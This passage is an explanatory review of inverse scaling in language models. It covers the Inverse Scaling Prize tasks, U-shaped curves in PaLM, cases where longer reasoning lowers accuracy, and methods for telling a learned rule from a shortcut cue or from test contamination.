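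In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks that show inverse scaling, with a prize pool of $250,000. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no higher prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not adequately show real-world consequences.

Entrants developed their tasks on GPT-3. The organisers then ran the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so nobody could win by exploiting quirks of one model family. They also had crowd workers answer a sample of each winning task, and the workers agreed with at least 98% of the labels. Without this check, an entrant could have won with a wrong answer key, because better models would disagree with it more often.

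McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes.

| Proposed cause | Example | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instruction | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "fonder" |
| The model imitates human mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | No |
| The question resembles an easier one | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or *not* a type of pigeon? | Dog |
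| Correct examples suggest a false rule | After ten examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, was a bad bet that won the right decision? | Yes |

The betting task is a clear example of an unsound shortcut, because judging a bet by its outcome gives the right answer in all ten examples but the wrong one in the test question. Small models guessed, probably because they could neither do the task nor detect the pattern. Larger models detected the pattern and followed it, so getting better at finding patterns can make a model less accurate when the pattern is misleading.

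Some of the curves have simpler explanations. In the task about John's pet, the right answer to every question was "yes", and accuracy typically fell from near 100% to near zero. A tendency to answer "no" that grew with model size would produce the same curve without any faulty logic. The organisers also chose the winners because they showed the effect, so the contest is evidence that inverse scaling exists but not that it is common.

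Instruction tuning didn't reliably help. In one task, the model must repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistake more often, and this trend was stronger in two series trained to follow instructions, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The organisers did not put the questions into the dialogue format used for Anthropic's tuned models, which may have affected those models' results. But on a task about breaking a repeated pattern, the only larger models to get any answers right were GPT-4 and OpenAI's tuned GPT-3 series.

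#### Curves that turn upward again

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, but it fell and then rose on six and rose throughout on one.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor task, an easier problem whose answer is wrong for the real one. In the beagle question, the distractor is to say what a beagle is. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task, so they score below chance. Large models can do the real task and ignore the distractor. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

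A U-shaped curve doesn't mean that the largest model has solved the task. On several tasks, PaLM 540B did no better than the 1-billion-parameter version, which mostly performed at about chance level. The curves also cover only four model sizes, so an upturn can depend on a single model.

One solved example in the prompt made all four declining curves flat or U-shaped. When the example also included reasoning, PaLM was almost perfect at every size on the task about John's pet. But a solved example also shows the model which task it is meant to do, and users rarely provide one.

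GPT-4 did very well on the tasks about bets and pets, but it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model on the altered quotations. So at least one of these failures got worse in a model that was much better overall. A known quotation is an especially strong cue, and a larger model has probably memorised it more firmly.

#### Looking for new cases

Later searches for inverse scaling have the same selection problem as the contest. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, and reports a very large average effect on them. Among thousands of questions, some will favour the smaller models by luck, and selecting the problems on which those models did better guarantees a large effect. To get a fair estimate, researchers would need to choose the problems using some models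 and measure the effect on others.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports a rerun of 375 cases in which a smaller model that handles images and text had beaten a larger one when both answered directly. When both had to reason step by step, the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the larger one took a clear lead in 101. One would expect a near-even split like this if size made no overall difference in these cases. Reasoning may have removed a real disadvantage of the larger model, or the smaller model's original lead may have been partly luck. Rerunning the direct answers would help distinguish these explanations. The change didn't come only from the larger models improving, because the smaller model became less accurate in 251 of the cases.

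### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

A model can also do more computation when answering by writing a longer chain of thought. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which this lowers accuracy. They tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, DeepSeek-R1, and two from the Qwen developers.

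They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they gave the model a reasoning budget, from zero (where the model allowed it) to many thousands of tokens. In the natural version, they set no budget, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

In the simplest task, the model must count how many things someone has. One prompt mentions a board game and a video game, then gives a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability relating to who gave them. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With a long reasoning budget, its reasoning included 2 as a possible answer but then treated the percentages as relevant because they were so precise, and it answered 26 (13 times 2). Its accuracy on such questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning got longer. When the distracting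 text was Python code, accuracy fell to about 80%.

Distractors about philosophy or psychology lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. The distractors that lowered it more offered something to calculate or run, which suggests that models took the same shortcut as in the kiwi error, where they used a number simply because it was there. However, the right answer to all these counting questions is 2, so a model that ignores everything after the first sentence would still answer every one correctly. A better test would include versions in which the later text changes the count.

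OpenAI's models mostly resisted the distractors, but they seemed to treat trivial questions as the famous puzzles they resembled. One such question, written by Gema and colleagues, gives the odds of a shared birthday in "a room of n people" and asks how many rooms there are. With a set reasoning budget, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors. They think the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to apply the famous solution.

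In another task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions followed study hours less closely and followed sleep and stress more closely, which sound relevant but predict little in these data. For one student with a grade of 7.3, the model predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a short reasoning budget and 5 with a long one. Showing the model 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely corrected the problem.

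#### Whether the length causes the errors

Performance often declined more steeply in the natural version, where the models chose how long to reason. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but there was no such fall when the researchers set the budget. On logic puzzles with many clues, nearly all the models did worse in their longer answers in the natural version, while results in the controlled version were mixed.

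Ranking answers by length can't show that longer reasoning causes errors. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes another explanation, in which mistakes cause the length because a model that starts well finishes quickly, while one that starts badly writes more as it tries to recover. Only the controlled version avoids this problem, but an instruction to think hard may lead the model to treat the question as harder than it looks. Gema and colleagues partly checked for this by telling models that they didn't have to use the whole budget, and the Claude models still did worse on the counting questions as the budget grew.

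The best-supported finding is therefore the fairly narrow one that longer reasoning made the 2025 Claude models more likely to use irrelevant numbers and code. It had little effect on ordinary school arithmetic, even with irrelevant sentences added. On the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, accuracy mostly stayed level or rose with longer reasoning, so larger size and longer reasoning mostly caused errors on different tasks.

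#### Results from 2026

Newer models generally gain from more reasoning, but not from every increase in effort. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on pairs of equivalent prompts about what is in front of or behind what. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy on the original prompts by 20.6 points and invariance, the consistency of the results within each pair, by 16.8 points. At medium and high effort, the model was nearly perfect on chains of up to 1,024 steps. On chains twice as long, wording mattered again even at high effort. Accuracy was 94% on the original prompts but only 65% on the equivalent ones, although no answers were cut off.

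*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests whether models can work out what context-dependent words refer to. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across item classes) rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at the highest reasoning effort. But accuracy fell when Claude Opus 4.6 went from high to maximum effort, when Gemini 3 Pro went from low to high, and when Gemini 3 Flash went from medium to high.

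GPT-5.2 without reasoning did worse than GPT-5-mini did at any of its settings, so a tester who compared only those configurations would conclude that the smaller model was better. Settings with the same name may also involve different amounts of reasoning in different models. The safest way to compare two models is to test both at every setting and plot accuracy against the number of tokens or the cost.

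*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) ran eight models on command-line tasks. Every model failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it solved at its lowest. The study ran each setting only once, so some of these reversals are probably ordinary variation between runs. According to the paper, they don't establish that the models were less likely to succeed on those tasks at the highest effort.

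None of these 2026 studies repeats the counting questions, and Anthropic has since replaced the Claude models that failed them. Repeating the test would be easy because the questions are short and a program can generate and grade them.

### Three explanations for a larger model's advantage

A larger model may do better than a smaller one from the same family on a published test for shortcuts because it learned the true rule, because it learned a rarer cue that the test doesn't cover, or because it saw the test during training. This last possibility, contamination, is a particular danger when comparing sizes, because larger models memorise more of the same data. McKenzie and colleagues cite a finding that a model ten times larger memorises about 19% more of its training data.

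Researchers can distinguish between these explanations with two sets of unpublished questions, one in which the suspected rarer cue still points to the right answer and one in which it points to a wrong answer.

| Explanation | Published test | New questions, cue agrees | New questions, cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | Advantage | Advantage remains | Advantage remains |
| Rarer cue | Advantage | Advantage remains | Advantage disappears or reverses |
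| Seen the test | Advantage | Advantage shrinks | Advantage shrinks |

New questions in which the cue still points to the correct answer separate memory of the test from both other explanations. The newly written counterpart to GSM8K and the newly generated CLADDER questions were both tests of this kind. The CLADDER questions ruled out memorised answers but still contained the generator's patterns.

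To separate a rarer cue from the true rule, a tester needs questions on which the two give different answers, and so has to find the cue first. The best place to look is the larger model's own errors, because a test designed around a small model's mistakes may miss them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that better models notice subtler cues. They fine-tuned models to rate how a beer feels in the mouth, using reviews in which a good feel always went with a good smell. When they broke that link, macro F1 fell by 0.23 for Llama 3 8B and by 0.03 for the older Llama 2 7B. This fits their suspicion, but Llama 3 also did worse than Llama 2 before they broke the link, so its fine-tuning may have gone badly.

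More than one explanation can also be true at once. A model may apply the rule in common cases, use a cue in rare ones and have memorized a few answers. The tester should therefore report the size of the advantage in each column, with its confidence interval, instead of choosing one explanation. The comparison needs at least four or five model sizes, because with only two or three, one badly trained model can create a false trend or hide a real one.
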